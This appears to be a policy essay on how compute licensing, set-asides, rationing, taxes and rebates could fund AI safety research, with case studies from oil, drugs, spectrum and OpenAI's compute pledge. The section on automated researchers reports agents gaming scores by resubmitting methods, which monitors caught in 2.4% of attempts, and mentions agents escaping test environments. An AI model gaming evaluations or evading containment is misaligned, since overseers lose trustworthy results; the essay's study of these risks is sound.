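Oil-producing countries have decades of experience with research conditions. Since 1998, Brazil's concession contracts have required companies to spend 1% of the gross revenue from their most productive fields on research and development. Under the earlier contracts, at least half of the money had to go to universities and institutes approved by the national petroleum agency, and the company could spend the rest in its own laboratories. The obligation grew with production and exceeded 4 billion reais, or roughly $800 million, in 2022.

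Brazilian universities gained laboratories they could hardly have afforded otherwise, and several foreign suppliers opened research centers in Rio de Janeiro. Much of the early money went into buildings and equipment, because the universities had to expand before they could do research on that scale.

It is less clear how much research the clause added. Petrobras, the state-controlled company that owed most of the money, had run a large research center since the 1960s and worked with universities in Rio since the 1970s, so it would surely have done some of the research anyway. The requirement to spend half outside the company probably had more effect than the 1% rate, because it changed who did the work.

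From its fourth licensing round in 1979, the Norwegian government let foreign oil companies know that doing research in Norway would count in their favor when it awarded exploration areas. It set no general rate, but under one type of technology agreement, a company promised to do in Norway at least half of the research needed to develop a field. The companies were competing for a few attractive areas, so they had a reason to offer more than the minimum.

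Norwegian institutes received a great deal of work this way. Esso paid for a laboratory near Trondheim that studied how oil, gas and water flow together through a pipe. Its experiments helped Norwegian researchers develop OLGA, a computer program that engineers around the world use to design long undersea pipelines. The agreements ended in the 1990s, when Norway adopted European rules against favoring domestic suppliers.

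The Norwegian government mainly wanted to build national expertise, so research that a company moved from Houston to Trondheim counted as a success. A licensor that wants more safety research gains nothing when a company moves research it was already doing. Oil companies also needed better pipelines and drilling methods, so they had a commercial reason to spend the money well. AI developers have a commercial reason to do some safety research well, such as work on making models follow instructions, but they have much less reason to do so when the research might show that a profitable model is unsafe.

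### Ordering and rewarding studies in children

American law on children's medicines offers a comparison between ordering research and paying for it. In the 1990s, most drugs prescribed to children lacked adequate instructions for that use because companies had tested them only in adults. Testing in children was expensive and rarely increased sales.

In 1997 Congress created a reward for studying drugs in children. A company that carries out the pediatric studies the FDA requests gets six more months without competition from generic copies, whatever the studies find. In 2003 the Pediatric Research Equity Act also required companies seeking approval for a new drug or a new use to study it in children, unless the FDA waives or defers the studies.

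The reward produced studies at a high price. *Labeling Changes and Costs for Clinical Trials Performed Under the US Food and Drug Administration Pediatric Exclusivity Extension* (Sinha, Najafzadeh and colleagues, 2018) examined 54 drugs that earned the extra months between 2007 and 2012. The studies cost a median of about $36 million, and the median net return to the company was $176 million. Patients and insurers paid for this because cheaper copies arrived six months later. The reward is also worth most for bestselling drugs, which may not be the ones children need most.

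The order costs the public less but works slowly. In *Completion Rate and Reporting of Mandatory Pediatric Postmarketing Studies*, Hwang, Orenstein and colleagues (2019) looked at 222 studies that the FDA had required for drugs and new uses approved between 2007 and 2014. By the end of 2017, companies had completed only about a third. They were already selling the drugs to adults, so the FDA had lost most of its leverage. Under the reward, a company gets nothing until it submits the studies.

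Developers often come back for new licenses, so a compute licensor could avoid part of this problem by refusing to consider the next run until the developer had finished the research it owed from the last one. The threat is weaker against a developer that plans no further large runs or can improve its existing model without a license.

The licensor could also copy the reward, perhaps by reviewing a developer's applications faster after the developer completes a valuable study. This would cost the public no money, but a faster review is worth most to the companies closest to the frontier.

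### What automated researchers achieved in August 2026

All of these designs assume that compute can be turned into safety research. The obvious objection, that compute does not supply research ideas, is weaker now that AI agents can do some of the research themselves.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program, tested how well such agents could mitigate ten kinds of bad behavior that public tests can already measure. These included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, making up facts, seeking power and obeying disguised harmful requests.

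For each behavior, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The process had several steps:

- Four other agents first surveyed the published research.
- Each of the five then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
- A monitoring model checked the code. It rejected methods that used test questions or copied the behavior of a stronger model.
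- The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five safety tests.
- The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

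The agents improved all ten behaviors. Their top-scoring methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the repaired models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Giving them a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results.

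The agents could see their scores and try again, while the humans submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not present the result as a direct comparison between agents and humans. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

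An agent still cost far less than a human researcher, at about $4 an hour to run compared with the $150 an hour that the study paid people. In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

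### When talent and ideas are scarcer than compute

The results strengthen the case for set-asides, since compute that runs an automated researcher does some of the work that would otherwise require people. But the study needed very little compute. The agents trained models with about 1,600 methods at half an hour each, or some 800 hours on one chip. The extra safety compute in the earlier example would provide about 300,000 times as much. Even counting the compute for running the agents and scoring the models, a licensor would run out of well-defined problems long before it used all of that compute.

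People still had to define the problems the agents worked on. Chen and colleagues had reliable tests for each of the ten behaviors, and they note that the agents have no target when a failure is rare or undiscovered. A developer could use up a large set-aside by repeatedly repairing the same ten behaviors, with little benefit.

Agents may also do bad research that looks good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Even without intending sabotage, automated researchers could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer might then trust a dangerous model because a large body of research indicated it was safe. In the Anthropic study, monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method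 to get a better score by chance. Public tests and hidden data made this cheating fairly easy to spot. Research without such tests needs more human judgment per unit of compute.

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2023 that training bigger models with more computing power can make AI more capable but cannot by itself solve the open problems in safety. They thought some of these problems might require breakthroughs, and they were uncertain whether technical work could solve them in time. They still favored spending much more on the problems because so few people had worked on them.

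The benefit of extra compute depends on how much of the research needs it. No one has measured that share, but Gan assumes that half of all safety learning requires no dedicated compute, for example because developers learn by watching their released models. The other half grows with the square root of the compute, so four times as much compute doubles it. In the earlier example, the 10% set-aside raises safety compute from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 3.3. Under Gan's assumption, the developer would learn about 41% faster. If nine-tenths of the learning needed no dedicated compute, the gain would be only 8%.

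Some safety research needs a lot of compute. The AI Futures Project mentions large scientific experiments and monitoring models while they work. Chen and colleagues expect the harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, so observing them reliably would take many long, expensive runs. Outside researchers are also more likely than a frontier developer's own staff to lack chips.

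A licensor should therefore expect the first few percent of a set-aside to be easier to spend well than the next twenty. It could raise the rate gradually, as the AI Futures Project suggests, while the number of researchers and tests grows. It could also let a developer meet part of the obligation with money that would go toward training researchers, building new tests and paying people to check what the automated researchers produce.

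## Rationing compute and changing its price to favor safety work

Under a set-aside, every licensee reserves the same share of its compute for safety work. When there is too little compute to license every sound project, a licensor can also favor applicants that offer more safety research. Governments can also change the price of compute so that safety work becomes cheaper relative to other uses.

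### Why scarcity forces a licensor to choose

A licensor that can approve every project that meets its standard never has to compare applicants. Once approving one project means refusing or shrinking another, the licensor also needs a rule for choosing among projects that meet the standard. Even a rule that looks neutral affects who gets compute. First come, first served, for example, favors companies with experienced lawyers and plans already on file.

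A licensor can ration compute only if permission to use it is scarce, for instance because the law caps the total compute that all licensees may use in a year. The existing scarcity of chips isn't enough, because sellers ration them by price and long contracts, and a developer may have bought or rented its chips before applying for a license.

Suppose the cap is 10 units of compute and three developers request 16 in total. Each pledges to use a share of its allocation for safety research. The licensor could give each developer 62.5% of its request, or it could fill the requests in order, starting with the highest pledge, until the compute runs out.

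| Developer | Request | Pledge | Compute after equal cuts | Safety research | Compute in order of pledge | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2% | 5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.04 |
| B | 5 | 10% | 3.125 | 0.3125 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 30% | 1.875 | 0.5625 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Total | 16 | | 10 | 0.975 | 10 | 1.44 |

Ranking developers by pledge produces almost 50% more safety research, but only because the licensor moves compute to developers that already planned to do more such research.

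The developers will change their pledges once they know the rule. With its 2% pledge, Developer A gets 2 units and keeps 1.96 of them for its own projects. If it pledges 11% instead, it moves ahead of Developer B and gets 7 units, of which it keeps 6.23 even if it honors the pledge. Developer B then gets nothing, so it has a strong incentive to offer 12%.

This bidding gives the licensor what it wants if the developers keep their promises. With A at 11%, safety research would rise to 1.67 units. But A gains more by pledging 11% and continuing to spend 2%. Safety research would then total 1.04 units, barely more than under equal cuts, and B would have lost its compute because it made an honest offer.

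Equal percentage cuts encourage a different kind of exaggeration, in which applicants request more compute than they need. If A asks for 16 units when it needs 8, its share rises from 5 units to 6.7. A licensor could discourage both kinds of exaggeration by taking a deposit that it returns as the research gets done, or by ranking applicants on what they delivered in the previous round.

### Quotas, reserves and permits

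Sastry and colleagues discuss two ways to make compute scarce in order to control the pace of AI progress. One is a compute quota, under which the government limits the amount of AI compute that manufacturers may produce each year. This slows the growth of compute and may give safety research time to catch up.

A quota also raises chip prices, which hurts users who already struggle to afford compute, probably including academic safety researchers. Chipmakers would probably lose profits and oppose the quota for as long as it lasted. They would also invest less in new factories, which take years and billions of dollars to build, so supply could not recover quickly if the government lifted the quota. The main drawback for a licensor that wants to steer AI development is that a quota does not let the government choose who gets the chips. It only prices out some buyers, and the largest developers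 are the least likely to be among them.

A compute reserve would give the government that choice. A government, or several together, would buy most or all of the most advanced AI chips at market value, then resell them or rent out their computing power at a rate it controlled. Manufacturers would still have a reason to build factories, and the reserve could refuse to supply large numbers of chips to buyers it had not vetted.

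In the paper's example, the reserve reviews every six months how well developers and society are coping with the risks. If it finds that AI is advancing somewhat too fast, it delivers half of each chip order from the previous six months and holds the rest for at least six more. It could also announce measures of safety and social resilience that must improve before it releases more chips.

That announcement would steer research, but only weakly if the chips were released to the whole industry. A developer that improved the measures would bear the cost alone and share the extra chips with its competitors. Releasing chips company by company would give each developer a stronger reason to improve the measures.

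A reserve would require a lot of public money. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, the rate mentioned earlier, a chip that sits in the reserve for a year loses almost a quarter of its value. The operator could recover some of this loss by renting chips out for graphics or less risky AI projects. The reserve's purchases might raise chip prices, although such a large buyer might be able to negotiate lower ones. Sastry and colleagues also warn that societies rarely let officials control the pace of an entire technical field, and that officials could misuse this power in many ways. Existing chips would stay in use, so the reserve could slow AI progress but not reverse it.

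Tradable permits would leave more of the decision to the market. The government would issue permits for a fixed total amount of training compute, and developers could sell any they did not need. The United States has used this method since the 1990s to limit sulfur dioxide from power plants. Plants that could cut emissions cheaply did so and sold permits to plants that could not, which lowered the total cost of meeting the limit.

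If compute permits could be traded, they would go to whoever expected to earn the most from a training run, regardless of safety. A licensor could correct for this by reserving some permits to reward safety research. The US sulfur dioxide trading program similarly reserved 300,000 permits for power companies that saved energy or used renewable sources. The companies claimed only a small share, partly because each permit required so much saved energy.

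A government could also limit the share of their own compute that developers spend on making models more capable. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares such a limit with a set-aside for safety in a model of three competing developers. The model starts from the same assumed 75% chance of catastrophe as Gan's single-developer model. Requiring all three developers to spend 25% of their compute on safety lowers that chance to 53.6%, while the best uniform limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1%.

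The limit looks so good partly because it is extremely strict. It stretches the most dangerous period from 18 to 69 months, and Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that capability research would get only about 0.06% of all compute. Total compute doubles every six months in the model, so 0.06% would eventually be a substantial amount, but for the first few years the limit would be close to a ban.

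### Singapore's competitions for data center capacity

Singapore uses merit to choose who can add data center capacity. Data centers use a lot of land, water and energy, which the country has to ration, and in 2019 the government paused their growth. It lifted the pause in 2022, when the Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority opened a pilot competition for new capacity. A second competition followed in 2025.

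| | Pilot round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2022 | December 2025 |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |
| Capacity | About 80 megawatts in total | 50 megawatts each |
| Announced | July 2023 | August 2026, provisionally |

EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) sets out the agencies' criteria. Applicants had to explain how their proposals would strengthen Singapore as a technology hub and what they would add to the economy through research, training and partnerships. They also had to meet minimum energy standards: at least 80% of the energy the building used had to reach the computing equipment, and at least half had to come from approved green sources such as biomethane or low-carbon hydrogen.

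Beyond the minimum standards, the agencies judged proposals "holistically". According to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026), the winners promised to exceed the sustainability requirements and to do research with local partners. There were at least five proposals for every award, so companies had a strong reason to offer more than the minimum.

Some of the promised research is taking place. DayOne, formerly the international business of GDS, is using capacity from the pilot round to build a 20-megawatt data center. It is working with the National University of Singapore on a testbed for data centers in tropical climates, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore's DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*. Better cooling saves DayOne money, so it might well have done some of this research anyway.

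A compute licensor could add safety research to such a list of criteria, but several features of Singapore's competitions would cause problems. Many winners rent space to other companies rather than train advanced models themselves, so a safety pledge would have to bind their tenants. Companies that lose can build across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, where many data centers went up during and after the pause. The agencies also have a separate route for companies with "uniquely differentiated value propositions", which could let a favored developer avoid the competition.

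The rounds are also far apart. In EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023), the agencies hoped to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, but the second round opened after 28 months. They now expect to consider a third in 18 to 24 months. An AI developer that missed one round might have to skip a generation of models.

### Why the United States stopped choosing radio licensees by merit

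American regulators awarded licenses for radio frequencies by merit for decades before abandoning the practice. Stations in the same area interfere with each other if they share a frequency, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to choose when several qualified applicants wanted the same license. It held comparative hearings, in which applicants argued before a judge about who would serve the public best. In a 1965 policy statement, the commission listed the factors that counted, such as whether an applicant owned other media, what programs it proposed and whether its owners would work at the station.

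The hearings were slow and expensive, and applicants designed their proposals around the list. In *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993), a federal appeals court struck down the preference for owners who promised to work at their stations. The commission had no good evidence that these stations served listeners better, and a winner could sell its station after a year.

In the 1980s, the FCC could not keep up with demand for mobile phone licenses by holding hearings, so it switched to lotteries for most of them. It received nearly 400,000 applications, many from speculators who never intended to run a network. One group won the license for Cape Cod in 1989 and soon sold it for about $41 million. Congress authorized auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first one the next year.

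Auctions let officials compare bids in money instead of judging promises. But the developer that bids the most for compute won't necessarily use it most safely. The FCC handled a similar problem by attaching conditions before the bidding started. In 2008 it required the buyer of one block of frequencies to let customers use any compatible phone and software. Verizon bought most of that block despite this condition.

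A compute licensor could likewise auction licenses that all carried the same set-aside. Bidders would offer less because of the condition, so the public would pay for the research through lower auction revenue. Ranking applicants by pledge is also a kind of auction, with bids in safety research instead of money. But a spectrum winner pays soon after the auction, while a developer may take years to deliver the research.

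### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Rationing sets the quantity of compute and lets its price adjust. A government could instead raise or lower the price with taxes and subsidies and let developers decide how much to buy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how this would affect safety.

In the model, developers compete for a single prize. Each buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. Xₚ is the compute it spends on performance and Xₛ the compute it spends on safety. Performance p and safety s follow two formulas:

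- p = B × Xₚ^β
- s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra compute. The θ term represents the effect of performance on safety. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. If θ is negative, safety and performance rise together, as they might for self-driving cars if customers only buy cars that are both capable and safe.

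A developer's chance of winning the prize equals its share of the total performance. Its chance of not causing a disaster is s ÷ (1 + s), where s is its safety level, so a safety level of 9 means a 90% chance. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster. If one does, nobody gets the prize, and each developer may suffer a further loss.

Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, dearer compute raises safety if and only if

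θ > α/β.

The reason becomes clearer when the first formula is put into the second:

s = (A ÷ B^θ) × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α−θβ). When θβ is greater than α, safety falls, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. In that case, making compute more expensive improves safety, because developers buy less of it for both purposes.

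If α and β are both 0.5, the condition becomes θ > 1. Suppose higher prices cause a developer with a safety level of 9 to halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, its safety level rises to about 12.7, and its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90% to 93%. If θ is 0.5, its safety level falls to about 7.6, and the chance falls to 88%. A real developer might also change how it divides its compute. Jensen and colleagues allowed for this, and the condition held in the cases they tested.

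Nobody knows the values of θ, α and β for frontier AI. The paper cites a 2022 Anthropic study in which larger language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates, which suggests that cheaper compute need not reduce safety. But that study measured harmlessness in ordinary conversations, and its models were much weaker than today's. The difficulty of controlling agents that can break out of their test environments may grow much faster as the agents improve.

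The condition also affects the choice between taxing compute and requiring a set-aside. If safety research depends mainly on people and ideas, α is small, and a set-aside adds little research. A small α also makes the condition easier to meet, so a tax is more likely to help. If safety research makes good use of compute, a set-aside becomes more attractive and a tax less so.

### Helping one developer more than another

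A government might prefer to subsidize only the developers it trusts. In the model, halving one developer's compute price may reduce overall safety, because its competitors take more risks to keep up. A large enough subsidy increases safety, because competitors fall so far behind that the subsidized developer no longer has to race and can spend its cheap compute on safety. The chance of a safe outcome approaches 100% as that developer's price approaches zero.

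That last result assumes developers care only about winning a fixed prize. A developer that also gains from having powerful AI sooner would keep pushing for performance after its competitors had dropped out. The policy would also create a monopoly in an industry that many people already consider too concentrated.

For smaller subsidies, the best recipient depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues examine two developers, one of which gets twice the performance from the same compute. When θ is high, meaning safety is much harder to achieve in more capable systems, subsidizing the leader is better than subsidizing the follower, because a bigger lead takes pressure off the leader. At the highest values of θ in their example, subsidizing neither is better still. When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the follower is better, because a wider gap would push the follower to take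 more risks.

Subsidizing the more careful developer is not always the best policy. In the model, it works if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer believes safety is very easy to achieve. If the two disagree only slightly about how easy safety is, or if either can cause the disaster, it may be better to subsidize the less careful one, because a careful developer that falls behind will take fewer risks to catch up. According to the paper, this reasoning would not apply to an organization that cares only about safety.

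These results depend on several simplifications:

- Developers need only compute, so shortages of researchers and data play no role.
- They all choose once, at the same time, and know one another's situation.
- No company can enter the race or leave it completely.
- The government sets prices but cannot control how a developer divides the compute it buys.

Jensen and colleagues could not prove their claims mathematically, so they solved the model on a computer for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held in all of them. The findings are more useful for warning which policies might backfire than for setting a tax rate.

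A newer model also suggests that making compute more expensive does not always help. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving every company more resources speeds up AI development, but that the effect on risk depends on how many companies are racing. With few competitors, extra resources can reduce the risk because companies spend some of them on safety. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect the result to be harmful, and extra resources increase the risk. Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a better policy may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

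### Fees that return as rebates

In the summary *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing compute prices alone is not especially promising. Tying the price to what a developer does, for example with a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

The licensor could do this by charging a fee on all licensed compute and returning the money to developers in proportion to their safety research. Suppose the three developers in the earlier example receive 2, 5 and 3 units in order of pledge, and the licensor charges $1 million per unit, collecting $10 million. Together the developers use 1.44 units for safety research, so each of those units earns a rebate of about $6.9 million.

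Developer A pays $2 million and gets back less than $0.3 million, while Developer C pays $3 million and gets back $6.25 million, a net gain of $3.25 million. The fee adds $1 million to the cost of each unit of compute, but using that unit for safety research earns a rebate of nearly $7 million. The rebate per unit shrinks as developers do more safety research, because the same money is shared among more units. If the number of safety units doubles, the rebate falls to about $3.5 million.

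Sweden has used a scheme of this kind since 1992 to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions from large boilers. Plants pay for each kilogram they emit and share the revenue according to how much useful energy they produce. Emissions per unit of energy fell by roughly 40% during the 1990s. But Sweden can measure emissions with instruments in the chimneys, and no comparable instrument exists for safety research. A rebate therefore gives every developer a reason to relabel other work as safety research, especially if the rebate is large.

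### Paying for safety research through the tax system

A tax credit offers a similar reward at the public's expense. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a ten-year, 25% credit for spending on AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the previous year, publish its findings with redactions where security required them, and maintain a public policy on how it manages the risks of more advanced models. In March 2025, the group began pushing Republicans in Congress to include the credit in a large budget bill, according to Axios (2025).

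How much the credit would be worth depends on its design. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a company with $40 million of qualifying spending. An ordinary 25% credit would cut the company's tax bill by $10 million. In the example, though, the company would instead pay no tax on $10 million of its income. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that would save it only $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent.

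The requirement to beat the previous year's spending could also make the credit very expensive for what it achieved. If a company raised its spending from $39 million to $40 million and received an ordinary credit on the full $40 million, the public would pay $10 million for $1 million of extra research. A credit on the increase alone would cost $250,000, but it would bring back the flaw in the 1981 research credit, which encouraged companies to hold down their spending in some years. Companies that make no profit would gain little from either version unless the government paid them the credit in cash or let them save it for later years.

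*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) argues that tax incentives suit a country that believes it is racing China, because they can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. It proposes a safety research credit, incentives for consumers to buy secure products, and rules that would reclaim tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work.

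The tax credit for rare-disease drugs inspired an earlier draft, according to TaxProf Blog. That credit has a clear test, since a disease generally counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. Safety research has no such test, and the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal covers eight areas, including data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, so a company could qualify with work that has little to do with losing control of an advanced system.

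A credit is easier to pass because it leaves capability research profitable, but that also makes it weaker, since a developer can claim it for hiring more safety researchers while training larger models as fast as before. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager cite a model by Han and colleagues in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development both reduce risk under some conditions, but only taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

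### The compute tax debate of 2026

American lawmakers proposed several taxes on AI in 2026, mostly to help workers who might lose their jobs. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes the main ones:

- Senator Ron Wyden proposed taxing the gross receipts of data center operators and ending several of their tax breaks.
- Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity.
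- Representative Greg Casar introduced a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. The rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in fields such as childcare and construction.

None of the three sets aside money for AI safety research, although Casar's job programs would include scientific research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

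The choice between taxing training compute and taxing tokens matters to a licensor. A tax on training compute makes stronger models more expensive to develop. A token tax falls on the use of models, so it makes serving customers less profitable and could even lead a developer to move chips into capability research. A token tax is also hard to define, and chip-hours are easier to count than tokens. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking how officials would identify a single token.

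Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the two purposes of such a tax also conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use brings in little money. They add that a compute tax would raise less as training became more efficient.

Salinas's tax would be far too small to change what developers do. An H100 cluster draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling and networking, so the tax would come to less than two cents per chip-hour, or less than 1% of the price if the chip rents for $2 an hour. But Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, more than the estimated $1.4 billion that Anthropic spends yearly on safety compute. A small tax could therefore do more for safety research by funding it than by discouraging other work.

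*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that any compute tax would slow productivity growth and push investment to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. The second objection is more serious for a licensor, which would lose control of any training that moved abroad. A tax of less than 1% is unlikely to drive training abroad, but one high enough to slow frontier training might.

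### Public compute and priority orders

A government can also buy compute and give it to safety researchers. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers computing power and data. Its first call was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

A much larger program could provide as much safety compute as the 10% set-aside added in the earlier example, which was equal to about 28,000 H100 chips running all year. Renting those chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost the government about $490 million. Researchers would be independent of the companies but, as with donated compute, would still need engineers and access to frontier models.

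Sastry and colleagues mention a more ambitious version, an international laboratory for AI safety modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its members would share the cost of a large computing cluster and use it to study how to understand and control AI systems. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that if a public project also developed advanced AI and put safety first, private competitors might become more cautious too.

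If chips are sold out, money alone may not get them quickly. The government can use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first, as Sastry and colleagues suggest for stocking a compute reserve. It still pays for the chips, so using the Act mainly changes which buyers have to wait.

That delay can harm other customers. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics ran short of its thyroid eye disease drug because its contract manufacturer had to give priority to COVID-19 vaccines. A priority order for safety research would similarly delay other buyers, who might include hospitals and universities as well as frontier developers. The government would also need to show that the order served national defense, which the act defines broadly.

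### Which of these tools need a license

Most ways of changing the price or supply of compute work without licensing anyone to train a model.

| Tool | Does it need a compute license? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Quota on chip production | No | Legal power over manufacturers |
| Compute reserve | No | Money to buy most new chips |
| Tradable permits | Yes, because the permit is the license | A cap on total training compute |
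| Awards by merit or auction | Yes, unless the government rations something else, such as electricity | More demand than supply |
| Fee with rebate | No | Records of compute use and safety research |
| Tax credit | No | A definition of qualifying research |
| Compute or token tax | No | Something officials can count |
| Public compute | No | Money, researchers and access to models |
| Priority order | No | A purpose that the law covers |

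A licensing system could still make several of these tools easier to administer. The tax authority would learn from license applications which developers use the most compute and how much they plan to use. If a developer had claimed a rebate for research it never did, the licensor could also refuse to license its next training run, which might worry a frontier company more than having to repay the money.

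## Checking that compute went to safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve compute for safety research. It disbanded the team at the center of that promise within a year, but it is still hard to say whether OpenAI broke the promise. A licensor that required developers to reserve compute for safety research would have the same difficulty checking each developer's compliance every year.

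### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got far less through the compute budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for additional chips between budgets.

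Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained publicly of "struggling for compute", and the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the account. Semafor summarized the investigation in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew, the investigation reported that the team had received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

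The team clearly got little compute. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads a single sentence, which was vague in several ways:

- The timing was unclear. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or small amounts at first and most of the compute in the last year. The four years end in July 2027, so under the last reading nobody could have shown in 2024 that OpenAI had broken the promise.
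- The base was open to misreading. "Secured to date" suggests the amount OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including chips it had ordered but not yet received. The South China Morning Post took the promise to cover compute secured over the next four years, which would be far more.
- The recipient was a problem rather than a team. OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count compute that the Superalignment team never saw. The post did say that the new team's work came on top of existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer, but it did not say how much compute those efforts used.

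The base matters most because OpenAI grew quickly. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that its computing capacity had risen from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the share of actual computation would be even smaller.

The age of the chips can also distort a percentage. Nvidia's A100 chip performs about a third as many operations per second as its successor, the H100. If a team had 2% of a company's chips, all A100s, and everyone else used H100s, the team would have only about 0.6% of the company's computing power.

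OpenAI's nonprofit parent has since made larger promises in dollars. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes a $25 billion pledge for health and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion to be spent on these and other causes in 2026. Money is easier to trace than compute, but the total is a poor measure of spending on safety research because the resilience program covers young users and preparation for biological threats as well as model safety.

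Anthropic's estimate of its safety compute is closer to what a licensor would need, but it covers only the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes. A developer that picks its own week can pick a flattering one, so a licensor should choose the weeks at random or ask for continuous records.

### From reported compute to added research

A reported compute figure counts only if the developer used the compute, the work was safety research, and the developer would not have done it anyway.

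Suppose a developer reports using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for safety research in the first year of a set-aside. An auditor confirms that the chips performed that much computation, but finds that 40% of it was ordinary product training. The developer had also used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for safety research in the year before the set-aside began.

| Step | Amount (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Reported and used | 5 |
| Ordinary product training | −2 |
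| Actual safety research | 3 |
| Safety research before the rule | −1.5 |
| Gain | 1.5 |

The gain is 30% of what the developer reported. A licensor that overlooked the product training would estimate the gain at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the true figure.

Even the 30% may be too high. If the company was growing and would have doubled its safety research anyway, the gain is zero. The licensor could compare the developer with others that the rule does not yet cover, but there are so few frontier developers that one company's change of plans could outweigh the rule's effect in the comparison.

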